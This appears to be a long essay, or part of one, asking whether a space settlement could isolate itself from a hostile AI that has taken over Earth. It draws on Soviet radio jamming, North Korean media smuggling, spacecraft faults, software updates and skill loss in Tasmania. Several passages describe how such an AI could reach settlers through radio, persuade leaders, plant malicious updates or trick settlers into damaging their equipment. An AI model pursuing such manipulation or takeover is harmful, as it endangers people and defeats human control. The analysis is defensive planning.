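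Suppose an AI on Earth transmits 20 kilowatts at 7.2 GHz from a 70-metre dish, roughly what NASA has long used to command distant spacecraft. That makes $G$ about 18 million. A settler on Mars with a one-metre dish ($A = 0.4$ square metres) and ordinary electronics ($T = 300$ kelvin, $\beta = 4$) would receive about 4 million bits per second when the planet is farthest from Earth. A palm-sized antenna would receive about 50,000, several times what intelligible speech needs. Even near Neptune, the one-metre dish would receive about 34,000. These estimates could be off by a factor of a few, but a settler still wouldn't need the settlement's large antenna to receive the transmission.

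The harder part would be getting the dish outside. Settlers would probably live under a thick layer of soil or ice that shields them from radiation, and it would block these radio waves too. Nobody could slip out, since every trip would need a suit and an airlock. But maintenance crews would go out regularly, and the rovers would already have antennas that somebody could retune.

Listening also leaves almost no trace. The same settler could send Earth about 25,000 bits per second with a ten-watt transmitter, but the signal might reveal the dish's position. The authorities could therefore enforce a ban on sending much more easily than the more important ban on receiving.

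They could also jam Earth's signal by transmitting noise on the same frequency. Noise from a one-watt jammer 10 kilometres away would arrive some 4,500 times stronger than the broadcast from Earth, although a dish pointed at Earth would reject most of the noise. The sender could also change frequency, and the listener could set up behind a hill that blocks the jammer.

Ships would be easier to control, because a few people at the landing site could inspect everything that came off them. But the inspectors and the crew of the main antenna would then be the people worth bribing or deceiving.

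### Foreign radio in the Soviet Union

The Soviet Union jammed foreign radio stations, with interruptions, from 1948 to 1988. *Memorandum to Central Committee from Politburo Members Ligachev and Chebrikov on Jamming* (1986) describes a system of 13 long-range and 81 local centres with a total power of about 40,000 kilowatts. The local centres suppressed broadcasts up to 30 kilometres from 81 cities, but the quality of the jamming dropped sharply beyond that.

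Officials had known about the leaks for decades. In April 1959 the secret police checked reception in more than 30 places and found that people in most of them could hear Voice of America, the US government's station, according to the KGB's *On the State of Jamming anti-Soviet Radio Programs of Foreign Radio Stations* (1959). The CPSU Central Committee's *Measures to Vigorously Counteract Hostile Radio Propaganda Directed at the Soviet Population* (1960) put the number of sets able to receive foreign stations at up to 20 million. Disabled veterans who understood electronics would add a shortwave band to an ordinary radio for 250 roubles, and people offered customers the same service in Moscow department stores.

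Parta (2007), in *Trends in Listening to Western Broadcasters in the USSR*, estimates that about a quarter of Soviet adults listened to Western radio each week in the 1980s. He used more than 50,000 interviews with Soviet citizens travelling abroad, who were not typical of the population, and a computer model to project the results onto the whole country. Later surveys inside the country suggested that 30–40% of adults had listened at some point during the Cold War, which supports his conclusion that the audience was large.

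Jamming did reduce listening. In a study from the early 1980s, after jamming of most stations had resumed, 51% of listeners said they tuned in less often. The American station Radio Liberty had a weekly audience of 10% in 1988, its last year of jamming, and 16.8% by late 1989. If the end of jamming caused the whole rise, the jammers had been keeping away about 40% of the potential audience. The true figure may be lower, because the upheaval of 1989 also drew people to the news. In some places jamming worked completely. The Hoover Institution's *Cold War Broadcasting Impact* mentions a man in Kazan who had never managed to hear Radio Liberty's programmes in his own language, Tatar.

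An early settlement would fit easily inside a 30-kilometre circle, so jamming should work better there than it did across the Soviet Union. But Parta found some of the highest listening rates in Moscow and Leningrad, where local jamming was presumably strong. Communist Party members listened about as much as everyone else. *Cold War International Broadcasting* (Johnson and Parta, 2008) adds that communist governments secretly circulated transcripts of the broadcasts among top officials, who wanted news that their own media and spies didn't supply. A settlement's leaders would be tempted to do the same, and they would be the most useful people for an AI to persuade.

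People also turned to foreign radio when their own government kept things secret. Soviet media said nothing about the Chernobyl nuclear accident for two days in 1986, and 36% of people in one survey first heard of it from Western radio. Settlers would have a strong reason to seek news from Earth if their leaders hid that the air system was failing.

### Smuggled television in North Korea

North Korea controls its borders and domestic network far more tightly than the Soviet Union controlled the airwaves, yet its citizens still watch foreign television. In a Seoul National University survey of 1,241 people who left between 2011 and 2020, more than 85% had seen South Korean media in North Korea, and about 45% had watched it often (Kim, 2025). The Daily Tribune's *The youth amid the korean war* (2024) reports a government survey of 6,350 defectors, which found that 83.3% had watched South Korean,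 Chinese or American programmes.

People who flee North Korea may be unusually curious about the outside, but two surveys of people still living there also found that nearly all had been exposed to foreign media. The figures were 49 out of 50 in the Asia Business Daily's *96% of North Korean Residents Have Watched Korean Dramas or Movies* and 34 out of 36 in a study for CSIS, a Washington research institute. Both samples are tiny, and people willing to answer such questions are probably less cautious than their neighbours.

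Most foreign media enters North Korea on USB sticks and memory cards, which could carry malware just as easily. Viewers know they risk punishment. Daily NK's *UMG releases 200-person survey on North Korea's shifting media landscape* reports that 75% of defectors had seen someone punished for watching foreign media. A 2020 law allows up to 15 years of forced labour for it.

But those who enforce the ban also sell exemptions. *North Korean defectors report executions for consuming South Korean media* (Kim, 2026) describes Amnesty International interviews in which defectors said that punishment depended mainly on wealth and connections. Families sold their houses to raise the $5,000 or $10,000 needed to get someone out of a re-education camp. An interviewee also said that "everyone knows everyone watches" South Korean media.

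North Korea closed its borders in January 2020, and its punishments became harsher. Over the next five years, courts sentenced 38 people to death for offences involving foreign culture, religion or superstition, compared with seven in the five years before, according to Deutsche Welle's *看韓劇是死罪…北韓文化禁令升級 接觸外國影視遭處決暴增250%* (2026). Foreign media still circulate, but it is hard to tell how much the crackdown reduced viewing, because few witnesses get out. The number of North Koreans arriving in South Korea fell from 1,047 in 2019 to 224 in 2025, according to Yeniçağ's *Kuzey Kore'den kaçanlar yaşadıklarını anlattı*.

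The Soviet government lasted for decades while a quarter of adults listened to foreign broadcasts each week, and North Korea's government is still in power. Such governments can tolerate leaks as long as most people don't act on what they hear. The Los Angeles Times' *North Koreans getting more foreign media than ever, study says* (2012) described a study in which wider access didn't seem to change North Koreans' views of their own country.

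A settlement hiding from an AI would have much less room for error. For a 99% chance that none of 1,000 settlers listens, each settler's chance of listening would have to be less than 1 in 100,000, assuming they decide independently. The Soviet weekly rate was about 25,000 times higher. One listener wouldn't necessarily doom the settlement, but he could pass on what he heard or follow the AI's instructions.

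### The two Samoas in 1918

Isolation protected American Samoa from the influenza pandemic of 1918. In November that year the steamer *Talune* brought the disease from Auckland to Western Samoa, then under New Zealand's military rule. About 8,500 people died there, more than a fifth of the population. American Samoa, less than 100 kilometres away, had no deaths. Its governor, the US naval officer John Poyer, learned of the danger by radio and put arriving ships under strict quarantine, while Samoans guarded the beaches against boats from Western Samoa.

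Geography helped, since boats are easy to see and the islands had few good harbours. But the islanders' cooperation probably mattered as much. Nobody wanted influenza, and news from neighbouring islands soon showed what the quarantine was preventing. In the Soviet Union and North Korea, people wanted what their governments banned and mostly saw no danger in it, so the police had to work against the public.

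Settlers would behave more like the American Samoans if an AI had visibly destroyed cities on Earth. If it took over quietly and friendly letters kept arriving from relatives, settlers would have much less reason to believe in the danger, and they might see a ban on reading the letters as a pretext. The settlement would also have to stay isolated for much longer than American Samoa did, perhaps for generations that had never seen any sign of the threat.

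Another weakness in the comparison with Samoa is that radio couldn't carry influenza. Poyer could keep ships away and still learn by radio when it was safe to relax the quarantine. Western Samoa's administrator, Robert Logan, cut off radio contact with American Samoa, apparently because he was annoyed that it had quarantined his mail boat, and his people received no medical help from there. Settlers afraid of a hostile AI would have to treat radio itself as a possible carrier and give up the warnings and offers of help it could bring.

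### Would a bunker on Earth do as well?

In the comments on Lankhof's *Security Among The Stars*, an appraisal of how settling space would affect existential risk, one reader guessed that very good shelters on Earth would be "wildly cheaper and easier" than space settlements and offer most of the same benefits. Another replied that people on Earth have a terrible record of keeping isolated places isolated. He wrote that a sleepy resident who leaves a vent open or orders a pizza could compromise a whole bunker, whereas space settlements "force isolation". He also argued that a serious mistake in a space settlement would kill people quickly, so the residents would learn to be careful.

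The commenter is probably right about the cost. In *Should We Colonize Space To Mitigate X-Risk?* (2019), Nick D and Rob S estimated that a shelter for 4,000 families would cost about $250,000 per family, or $1 billion. They scaled down Elon Musk's estimates for a Martian city and calculated that just transporting what the same number of people would need would cost $1.6 billion to $160 billion. They add that a space settlement would be more likely than the shelter to fail before anyone needed it.

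The reply about forced isolation holds for people and germs. People can't wander into a settlement surrounded by vacuum, and a traveller who caught a disease on Earth would probably fall ill during the months of the voyage. Its author was mainly thinking of biological hazards, and he allowed that a bunker might be leaky only against those. But radio signals cross a vacuum, weakening only as they spread out with distance. An airlock makes it harder to put up an antenna, but so do several metres of rock, and a bunker's residents could cut its cables as easily as settlers could switch off a dish. Both kinds of refuge therefore depend on rules to keep messages out. A reader of Nick D and Rob S's essay wrote that a shelter on Earth would have to impose isolation "as a matter of policy", and a settlement would have to do the same with its radios.

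Lankhof defends Musk's plans in *The goodness of being multi-planetary*, a blog post from Oxford's Uehiro Centre. He calls spacecraft natural quarantines and adds that communication delays limit the spread of dangerous information. Spacecraft do work as quarantines for disease, but a communication delay only makes information arrive later. Lankhof also lists rogue AI among the hazards that spreading to other planets does not affect.

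Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015), in *Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes*, argue that a good refuge should be self-sufficient and isolated from the rest of the population. They favour refuges that are independent of the Earth's surface, whether underground, underwater or in space. These criteria are sensible for an epidemic or a catastrophe that blocks sunlight, but they barely cover a danger that travels by radio, because a refuge can grow its own food and recycle its own air while still receiving transmissions.

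One advantage of distance is that a space settlement is harder to abandon than a bunker. Nick D and Rob S concluded that a government could easily abandon a shelter on Earth when money or interest ran out, while bringing every colonist home from Mars would cost billions. The advocate of shelters thought this settled the debate in favour of space. But people who can't leave are likely to want contact with Earth even more.

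### Liberty and consent

To enforce the ban, the authorities would have to search homes, open parcels and check what every device could receive. North Korean police can imprison a family for watching a film, but a settlement's authorities could have even more power over residents because they would probably also run the air and water. In *An Essay on Extraterrestrial Liberty* (2008), the astrobiologist Charles Cockell argued that lethal surroundings will require stricter safety rules than any on Earth, and that people will depend on one another so heavily that tyranny becomes easy.

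A ban on information would make such a government harder to challenge. A commenter on the Uehiro Centre post warned that a society organised around avoiding extinction gives power to whoever defines the risk. On an isolated Mars, only the officials who monitored Earth would know whether the danger had passed. They could keep their emergency powers by saying that it had not, and no one else could legally check.

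Settlers could limit this danger by splitting the air supply among several independent plants and giving control of it to people who don't enforce the ban. They could also let a few citizens, chosen by lot for short terms, see whatever the officials saw. But those citizens would also be exposed to the AI's messages, so this protection for liberty would reduce security.

The founders could at least agree to all this before they left. Small communities have freely chosen separation. When a volcano threatened the South Atlantic island of Tristan da Cunha in 1961, Britain evacuated the roughly 260 islanders. After more than a year in England, with its jobs, shops and television, they voted by 148 to 5 to go home. The Amish, a Christian group in North America, restrict technology and contact with outsiders, yet most of their children join the church as adults.

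Children born in a settlement would have had no such choice. Courts often let parents make decisions that shape their children's lives. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Justice Douglas partly dissented because the court had not asked most of the children what they wanted. An Amish teenager who disagrees can still move to the next town, but a teenager on an isolated Mars would have nowhere to go, since even a ship to Earth would not offer an escape if a hostile AI controlled the planet.

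The founders could promise each new generation a vote on whether to stay isolated. But settlers who reconnected to Earth would expose everyone, including those who had voted against it, whereas an Amish family that buys a television exposes mainly itself. A minority that wanted isolation would therefore need a separate settlement with its own air supply, and a minority that wanted contact would have to go without it or break the law.

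## What would isolation cost when something breaks?

Crews in space depend on Earth for much more than cargo. When a machine on the International Space Station fails, specialists on the ground usually find the cause, send corrected software and talk the astronauts through the repair. Doctors advise them when they fall ill, and forecasters warn them of solar storms. A settlement that refused all messages from Earth would have to do these jobs itself.

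Solar storm forecasting would probably be the easiest job for settlers to take over from Earth. Fast particles from a storm can reach Mars within minutes or hours, and settlers outside would need to take shelter. They could watch the Sun with their own telescope and particle detectors, but they would see only the half that faces Mars. Observers near Earth can often see an active region before the Sun's rotation turns it towards Mars. Without those observers, the settlers would get less warning unless they launched their own satellites.

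Isolation would make medicine harder. Zena Cardman, whose Crew-11 dealt with a medical emergency on the space station, told Supercluster that astronauts are very well trained to stabilize a situation. A stable patient on the station can return to Earth within hours. An isolated settlement would have to provide all of the patient's treatment itself, and it couldn't have a specialist for every disease.

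### Faults that needed the ground

The best figures on mechanical trouble come from *Safe Human Expeditions Beyond Low Earth Orbit (LEO)* (Valinia, Allen and colleagues, 2022), a study for the NASA Engineering and Safety Center. It records 67 high-priority faults on the space station from 2002 to 2019, of which 33 were failures in the station's own systems that needed urgent diagnosis. Buckland, Parisi and colleagues, in *NASA's Identified Risk of Adverse Outcomes Due to Inadequate Human-Systems Integration Architecture*, put the average at 1.7 urgent faults a year over the station's life, but at three or four a year while the equipment was new. They add that 10 of the 11 crewed Apollo missions had significant faults for which the astronauts relied heavily on experts on Earth.

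Nobody knows how many of these faults the astronauts could have solved alone, because they never had to try. More than 80 specialists support the station at any time, with over 600 years of combined experience on its systems. Valinia and colleagues estimate that a four-person Mars crew would have about 91 years of combined relevant work experience, spread over everything on board. They found no evidence, inside or outside NASA, of how a small group that depends on complex equipment could survive a long expedition without live support. Nuclear submarines go silent for long periods, but they carry 50 to 100 people with the relevant skills, and they return to port.

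In December 2013, for example, one of the International Space Station's two external cooling loops became too cold, and its pump shut down automatically. More than 30 alarms sounded in the first half hour. Without the loop, vital electrical equipment could overheat, but if the loop stayed too cold, water in a heat exchanger could freeze and burst the barrier separating it from the ammonia coolant, which could then reach the crew. Controllers on the ground moved some equipment to the other loop, switched some off and restarted the pump, while the astronauts mostly carried on with their normal day.

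The cause was a valve about 30 degrees out of position. The station had no sensor for the valve's position and calculated it from the flow, so engineers had to test the valve remotely to find the fault. According to *NASA Engineering and Safety Center 2021 Study* (Vera, McTigue and colleagues, 2022), the engineers tried remedies for seven days before deciding that astronauts should replace the whole pump module on a spacewalk. The response took 14 days of round-the-clock work, in four shifts a day.

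Valinia and colleagues worked out how the same fault would unfold on a ship whose radio signals take 20 minutes to reach Earth. The crew would have to carry out the urgent steps alone, and any advice from Earth would be based on information at least 40 minutes old by the time it arrived. An isolated settlement would get no advice from Earth, and the settlers would have to fill all four shifts themselves.

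The danger can be put in a formula. If urgent faults occur at a rate of $\lambda$ a year, and the settlers fail to solve a fraction $u$ of them without Earth, the chance of at least one unsolved fault in $t$ years is

$$1 - e^{-\lambda u t}$$

If faults occurred at the station's rate of 1.7 a year and settlers couldn't fix 1% of them, they would have a 57% chance of at least one unsolved fault within 50 years. To get that chance below 1%, they could fail to fix no more than about one fault in 8,500. An unsolved fault might not kill anyone, especially if the settlement has several separate air plants. But a town has far more machines than a space station, and all of them would be new in the early years, so faults could be more frequent.

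### How useful is late advice?

NASA has practised missions with delayed communications in an undersea laboratory, in the desert and in mock spacecraft. Vera and colleagues quote a 2012 review of these exercises, which found that once the one-way delay reached 300 seconds, crews performed much as they did with no contact. In a separate computer simulation of a life-support system, 24 teams of three took significantly longer to repair failures when messages were delayed. It made no difference whether they typed or spoke.

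A delay of 300 seconds corresponds to 90 million kilometres, and Mars is farther away than that for all but a few months of every 26-month cycle. So if the finding holds, settlers there would have to handle any fast-moving emergency without Earth's help, whether or not they had cut the link. Isolation would deprive them of slower help from Earth, such as a week of tests on a faulty valve or a second opinion on a tumour.

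The evidence for this is thin, though it offers advocates of isolation some comfort. Most of the exercises lasted less than three weeks and involved six people or fewer. According to Vera and colleagues, they also lacked consistent measures of task difficulty and realism. Researchers who tested a 50-second delay on the space station warned that simple simulations may understate the harm in complex or dangerous situations. A ten-day exercise also can't show what happens when a fault takes 14 days to fix.

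### Spacecraft saved and lost by commands

In November 2023 the probe Voyager 1, more than 24 billion kilometres from Earth, began sending unreadable data. It could still receive commands, so engineers sent one that made its data computer return a copy of its memory. They also consulted old manuals, according to Universe Today, and found that about 3% of the memory was corrupt because a single chip had failed.

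Nobody could replace the chip, so the engineers moved the lost software elsewhere. No free space in the memory was large enough to hold it all (NASA, 2024), so they split it into sections, stored these in different places, and corrected the references to the old locations. They sent the first part on 18 April 2024. A signal takes 22.5 hours each way, so they learned only on 20 April that it had worked. SpaceNews (2024) reported that two of the four science instruments resumed after commands on 19 May, and the other two after further work.

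Three other spacecraft were lost after mistakes in what people on Earth sent them. The Viking 1 lander had been working on Mars for six years when a faulty command cut off communications on 11 November 1982, according to NASA. The command was meant to install new software for charging the ageing batteries, but it overwrote data that the lander used to point its antenna. NASA JPL's *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* reports that engineers gave up after sending commands for several months without an answer.

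The Soviet probe Phobos 1 shut down on its way to Mars in 1988 after receiving a faulty command sequence from Earth, according to NASA HEASARC's *Phobos 1*. The Space Review traces the fault to one wrong character in software uploaded on 29 August. The error switched off the system that kept the probe pointing the right way, which engineers would do only during ground tests, and the probe had no safeguard to prevent it. The solar panels turned away from the Sun and the batteries ran down. Controllers realised only on 2 September, when the probe missed a scheduled contact.

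NASA's *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Spacecraft Loss of Contact* (2007) traces the loss of the orbiter to an attempt to fix an inconsistency that was too small to matter. In September 2005, operators updated an antenna setting on the orbiter's two redundant control systems, but entered it with slightly different precision on each. When they tried to correct the difference in June 2006, they wrote the new value to the wrong place in memory. This disabled the limits on how far the solar panels could turn and corrupted the direction in which the antenna would point in an emergency.

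Nothing happened for five months, until a routine command on 2 November 2006 drove a solar panel against its stop and the orbiter went into its emergency mode. In that position the Sun shone directly on one battery, which overheated. The power software treated the heat as a sign of overcharging and stopped charging that battery, and the other couldn't carry the load alone. The antenna was pointing away from Earth, so controllers couldn't see any of this, and both batteries were probably flat within 12 hours.

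Four cases are too few to show whether signals from Earth do more good than harm. Rescues and losses make the news, but thousands of ordinary commands kept Viking 1 running for six years and Mars Global Surveyor for ten. Isolation wouldn't end mistaken commands, because settlers would still send commands to their own satellites and machines, with fewer colleagues to check them. The Mars Global Surveyor team followed its procedures, but these weren't enough to catch the errors, according to NASA JPL's *Report Reveals Likely Causes of Mars Spacecraft Loss*. NASA's review board found no direct evidence that earlier staff cuts caused the loss, but thought such cuts can increase risk.

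Unlike a settlement, all four spacecraft also had nobody on board. Settlers could turn an antenna like Viking's by hand or replace a chip like Voyager's. They could therefore receive advice from Earth as plain text and carry it out themselves, without letting any machine obey commands from Earth directly. This would keep much of the help that saved Voyager 1 and give settlers a chance to spot errors like the one that ended Phobos 1. They would still have to judge whether the advice came from an engineer or from a hostile AI trying to trick them into damaging the settlement.

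### Should the settlers install updates?

Developers keep finding flaws in large programs for years. Updates from Earth would fix known flaws in the settlers' software, but an update may contain malicious code, as one from SolarWinds did. Refusing updates would avoid that risk but leave the flaws in place, and an AI on Earth would know about them because publishers usually announce what an update fixes.

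How much a missing patch matters depends on the kind of flaw it would fix. A security flaw does harm only when an attacker can get input to the program that contains it. In a settlement that accepted no messages or cargo, the only possible attackers would be settlers and software already inside, so most security patches would do little good. A settlement that still read mail would need patches above all for the programs that open it. The computers running the air supply could go without most security patches if they were properly separated from the settlement's other computers.

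Other flaws need no attacker. In 2015 the US Federal Aviation Administration warned that the generators of a Boeing 787 airliner could all shut down after 248 days of continuous power, because a counter in their control software would overflow. A common type of counter has room for $2^{31}$ steps, and if it counts hundredths of a second, it fills up in

$$\frac{2^{31}}{100 \times 86{,}400} \approx 248.6 \text{ days}$$

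Airlines could avoid the problem by switching the power off and on again in time, but only because someone had told them about it. Older software that counts seconds from 1970 in the same way will overflow its counter on 19 January 2038. An air gap doesn't prevent faults like these, and an isolated settlement would have to find and fix them itself.

A trusted update can also do great damage by accident. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to Windows computers running Falcon, its program for detecting attacks. The file required Falcon to check 21 pieces of information, but another part of the program supplied only 20. Falcon tried to read the missing one from memory it wasn't allowed to access, and because it ran at the deepest level of the system, the whole computer crashed. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed. Airlines cancelled thousands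 of flights, and hospitals postponed operations.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Machines that had already crashed often couldn't stay running long enough to receive the correction, so technicians had to go to many of them and delete the file by hand. Computers that were switched off or offline during those 78 minutes were unaffected. A settlement that held every update for a week would also have been unaffected, and would have heard about the disaster before installing anything. Waiting works much better against accidents, which usually become apparent quickly, than against an attacker who plans for the delay.

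This protection depends on millions of other customers installing the update first and reporting problems. Settlers who had cut the link and wrote their own patches would have no earlier users to find the faults. They could still test each patch on a spare machine, update one air plant at a time and keep the old version ready. They would also need software like Falcon less, since it mainly defends against attackers who arrive over a network.

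It seems reasonable for a silent settlement to refuse security updates and repair only faults that could stop a machine. To make those repairs, the settlers would need the source code, the tools that turn it into working programs, and people who understand both. Manufacturers rarely hand over source code, so the founders would have to insist on it before buying anything.

### Tonga without its cable

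On 15 January 2022 the Hunga Tonga–Hunga Ha'apai volcano erupted in the South Pacific. It covered much of Tonga in ash, sent a tsunami across its islands and broke the undersea cable that carried nearly all of the country's international communications. About 105,000 people lost their internet connection and most contact with the outside world just as they needed help. A second cable, linking Tonga's main island to its northern islands, also broke.

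For the first few days, the government and foreign embassies relied on a few satellite phones. Nobody could get a full account of the damage, so Australia and New Zealand sent aircraft to photograph it, then ships with drinking water and supplies. Within about a week, satellite links had restored some international calls and slow, patchy internet. Families abroad struggled to send the money that many Tongan households depend on. A repair ship replaced around 90 kilometres of cable, and the main connection came back on 22 February, after 38 days. The northern islands' connection took about a year and a half to restore.

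The eruption and tsunami killed only a handful of people in Tonga, and there is little sign that losing the cable added many deaths. That is mildly encouraging for isolation, but Tongans could breathe the air and grow food. The satellites, aircraft and ships that replaced the cable also all came from outside, and an isolated settlement would have refused them.

The aid also risked bringing COVID-19 to Tonga, which had kept the virus out almost completely, so relief crews tried to deliver their supplies without contact. In early February, two workers at the port where aid was arriving tested positive, and the country's first outbreak followed. Most Tongans had been vaccinated by then, so accepting the aid was still clearly sensible. Settlers with a broken air plant would face a similar choice about accepting help, but they would have no protection against a hostile AI comparable to a vaccine.

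### What would lower the cost?

Spare parts are the obvious precaution. Suppose a settlement has ten pumps and each fails at random about once in ten years. The settlement should expect two failures in the two years or so between ships, and six spares would be enough with 99% confidence. For the same confidence over 20 years without ships, it would need 31 spares. These would have to survive two decades in storage, and the settlement would need a similar stock of everything else that wears out.

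The six spares are enough only if the settlers use the same pump everywhere, so that any spare fits any pump. If the ten pumps were all of different designs, the settlers would need two spares of each, or 20 in all, for about the same confidence over two years. Valinia and colleagues recommend interchangeable parts for deep-space craft, along with simply designed equipment that crews can reach, open and test.

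They also advise repairing parts instead of replacing whole units. When a stack of cells failed in the space station's oxygen generator in 2010, the crew replaced the large unit that contained it. This was quick, and a later ship could bring another unit, but a settlement that did the same would soon run out of spares. Settlers who could open the unit and change a single cell would need far fewer of them. Printing parts on site could also help if the settlers had the right raw materials.

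Stored documents are easy to carry but hard to use. NASA's Space Shuttle programme accumulated nearly a million problem reports in about 50 separate systems that used different terms, and investigators of the 2003 *Columbia* disaster found that nobody could see patterns across them. Valinia and colleagues argue that accidents often happen because an organisation cannot connect facts it already has on file. A settlement would need one searchable archive, with some of it on paper in case the computers failed.

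Somebody also has to understand the documents. A settlement of 1,000 people that matched the space station's 80 specialists would need about one resident in twelve for that job alone, and would have to keep training replacements. Machines could do some of the work, though Valinia and colleagues doubted in 2022 that extending the AI methods of the time would produce systems able to diagnose and repair unexpected faults. AI has improved so much since then that their doubt may be out of date, but people hiding from a hostile AI would have good reason to hesitate before trusting another AI to maintain their air supply.

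Before any cut-off, the settlers could at least test how well they would cope by handling every fault themselves for some years, while engineers on Earth watched and stepped in only to save lives. How often the engineers stepped in would give a rough estimate of $u$, the share of faults the settlers can't solve alone. At the station's average rate, ten years would bring about 17 urgent faults. Even if the settlers solved all of them, $u$ could still be as high as 16%, at the usual 95% confidence. They would also need to practise on hundreds of staged breakdowns, preferably designed by someone trying to find faults they can't solve.

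## Could an isolated settlement keep its knowledge and industry?

After a few decades of isolation, the spare parts would run out and the people who had trained on Earth would be dying. The settlers would then have to make their own equipment and teach each new generation to do the same. Estimates of the population a lasting settlement needs range from 22 people to more than 100 million.

### How many people would it need?

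The estimates differ so much partly because they cover different requirements. A settlement needs enough people to avoid inbreeding, enough labour to keep everyone alive, and enough specialists to make every essential part, including computer chips.

| Requirement | Estimate | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping an outpost going | 22 | Earth sends supplies |
| Avoiding inbreeding | 98 | Settlers follow rules about who has children together |
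| Avoiding inbreeding | 14,000 to 44,000 | The population also has to survive a disaster |
| Labour for survival | 110 | Everyone shares one dome, with no computers or robots |
| Modern industry | About 1 million | A city makes everything it needs |
| Modern industry | At least 100 million | Nobody gives up any of today's technology |

The figure of 22 comes from a George Mason University computer simulation that had not yet been peer reviewed when Readly (2023) reported it. The simulated settlers depended on supplies from Earth, so the result is a poor guide to how an isolated settlement would fare.

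Small populations lose genetic diversity because some gene variants fail to reach the next generation by chance. If $N_e$ people have an equal chance of becoming parents, the share of diversity left after $t$ generations is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{2N_e}\right)^t$$

With 50 such people, a settlement would lose about 10% of its genetic diversity over ten generations, or roughly 250 years. With 500, it would lose about 1%. In simulations of a starship crew, Marin and Beluffi found that a group could survive for many generations if it began with more than 98 people. The anthropologist Cameron Smith recommended 14,000 to 44,000, so that the crew could lose many of its members and still be diverse. Frozen sperm and embryos would let a smaller group stay diverse, but they wouldn't add to its workforce.

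The estimate of 110 for labour comes from comparing the hours that survival takes with the hours people have. Sharing saves time. If a job would take one person alone $r_i$ hours a year, each of $n$ people sharing it has to spend $r_i/n^{a_i}$ hours, and the settlement survives if

$$\sum_i \frac{r_i}{n^{a_i}} \le W$$

where $W$ is the working time available per person. Running an oxygen plant has an exponent $a$ of about 0.7, so 100 people would each spend a twenty-fifth of the time that a hermit would. Putting up a building has an exponent of only 0.3.

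The value of $W$ seems to be wrong. The calculation allows ten hours in every 24 for sleep, meals and washing, which leaves 14, and removes a quarter of the workforce to account for the young and old. But it subtracts that quarter from the ten hours instead of the 14, which gives 7.5 working hours a day instead of 10.5. With 10.5 hours, the minimum might fall to between 35 and 70 people. However, the hours assigned to each job are rough judgements, so the true minimum could just as well be above 110.

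A larger problem is that the calculation counts hours and not skills. About 80 working adults would have to know how to smelt iron, make glass, solar cells and spacesuits, deliver babies and treat cancer. If the settlement needs $K$ separate skills with $m$ people trained in each, one person can master $k$ of them, and a share $w$ of the population does this work, the population has to be at least

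$$n = \frac{K\,m}{k\,w}$$

With 100 skills, three people for each, three skills per person and half the population at work, a settlement needs 200 people. With 100,000 skills, five people for each and one skill per person, it needs a million. These inputs are invented, but they show how estimates can differ by a factor of thousands without anyone making a mistake. Elon Musk's figure of a million people for a self-sustaining Martian city and the novelist Charles Stross's guess of at least 100 million for today's technology are both, in effect, guesses about $K$.

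Chips raise $K$ more than almost anything else. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, employs over 80,000 people. It relies on machines from the Dutch company ASML, which employs over 40,000 more and buys from thousands of suppliers. But a water pump doesn't need an advanced chip. Intel's first microprocessor, from 1971, had 2,300 transistors, and in 2021 Sam Zeloof made a chip with about 1,200 transistors in his parents' garage. He bought his silicon wafers and chemicals, which settlers would have to make.

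Settlers may find it easier to bring chips than to make them. If 10,000 settlers needed 100 chips each and replaced them every 20 years, they would use ten million in two centuries. At one gram each, the chips would weigh ten tonnes, a small part of what the largest planned cargo ships could carry. But nobody has stored chips for two centuries, and the settlers would be relying on parts made on Earth.

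### How small groups lose skills

A settlement with enough specialists at the start could still lose their skills later. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, built a mathematical model of how this could happen in an isolated population. In each generation, $N$ learners try to copy the most skilled person of the generation before. Most fall short, typically by an amount $\alpha$ that is larger for skills that are harder to learn. The results also vary, by an amount $\beta$, so luck or experiment occasionally makes a learner better than the teacher, and the next generation then copies that learner. Average skill changes in each generation by

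$$\Delta \bar{z} = -\alpha + \beta\,(0.577 + \ln N)$$

More learners mean a better chance that one of them will make up for the usual losses. Skill grows only if $N$ exceeds

$$N^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 0.577}$$

The threshold is about 620 learners if $\alpha/\beta$ is 7 and about 4,550 if it is 9, so a group can get better at easy skills while losing hard ones.

Henrich applied this to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. About 4,000 people lived there when Europeans arrived. Henrich estimates that about 800 of them would have been in the pool for any one skill. The Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including nets, boomerangs and barbed spears. At Rocky Cape in Tasmania, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000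 years ago, but one for every 15 from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools then vanished, while stone tools improved slightly.

Henrich disputes some archaeologists' view that the Tasmanians' simple toolkit was a sensible response to a harsh climate. Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, is colder than Tasmania, yet people there made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps with seven tools. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and exchanged techniques with larger groups to the north.

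Read (2006), in *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill*, replied that the Tasmanians' tools were good enough for their work, and that people probably dropped skills because they had changed how they got food. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, accept only one clear loss, bone points, which people made by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. The Tasmanians kept making woven baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters, which are all harder to make, so the loss of bone points does not fit the claim that hard skills are lost first. Much of the written record also dates from 1829 to 1834, when war and disease were destroying Tasmanian society, so it may omit things that people had only recently stopped making.

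Vaesen and colleagues also argue against the model on the grounds that people in small societies learn mostly from their parents, and that group size would make no difference if everyone did so. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, answer that Henrich had already allowed for this. If people copy the best practitioner only some of the time, skills change more slowly but the threshold stays the same. However, his equation for this case assumes that children learn their parents' skills with no loss on average. If skills also got worse from parent to child, the threshold would be higher.

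Evidence from other societies is mixed on whether complex technology depends on population size. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside another possible cause, such as the risk of going hungry, and six of them found no link between population size and complex technology. Henrich and colleagues reply that those six counted only the people in each group, although groups often learn from their neighbours. One of the two studies that did find a link, *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013), found that larger populations of farmers and herders had richer and more complex toolkits.

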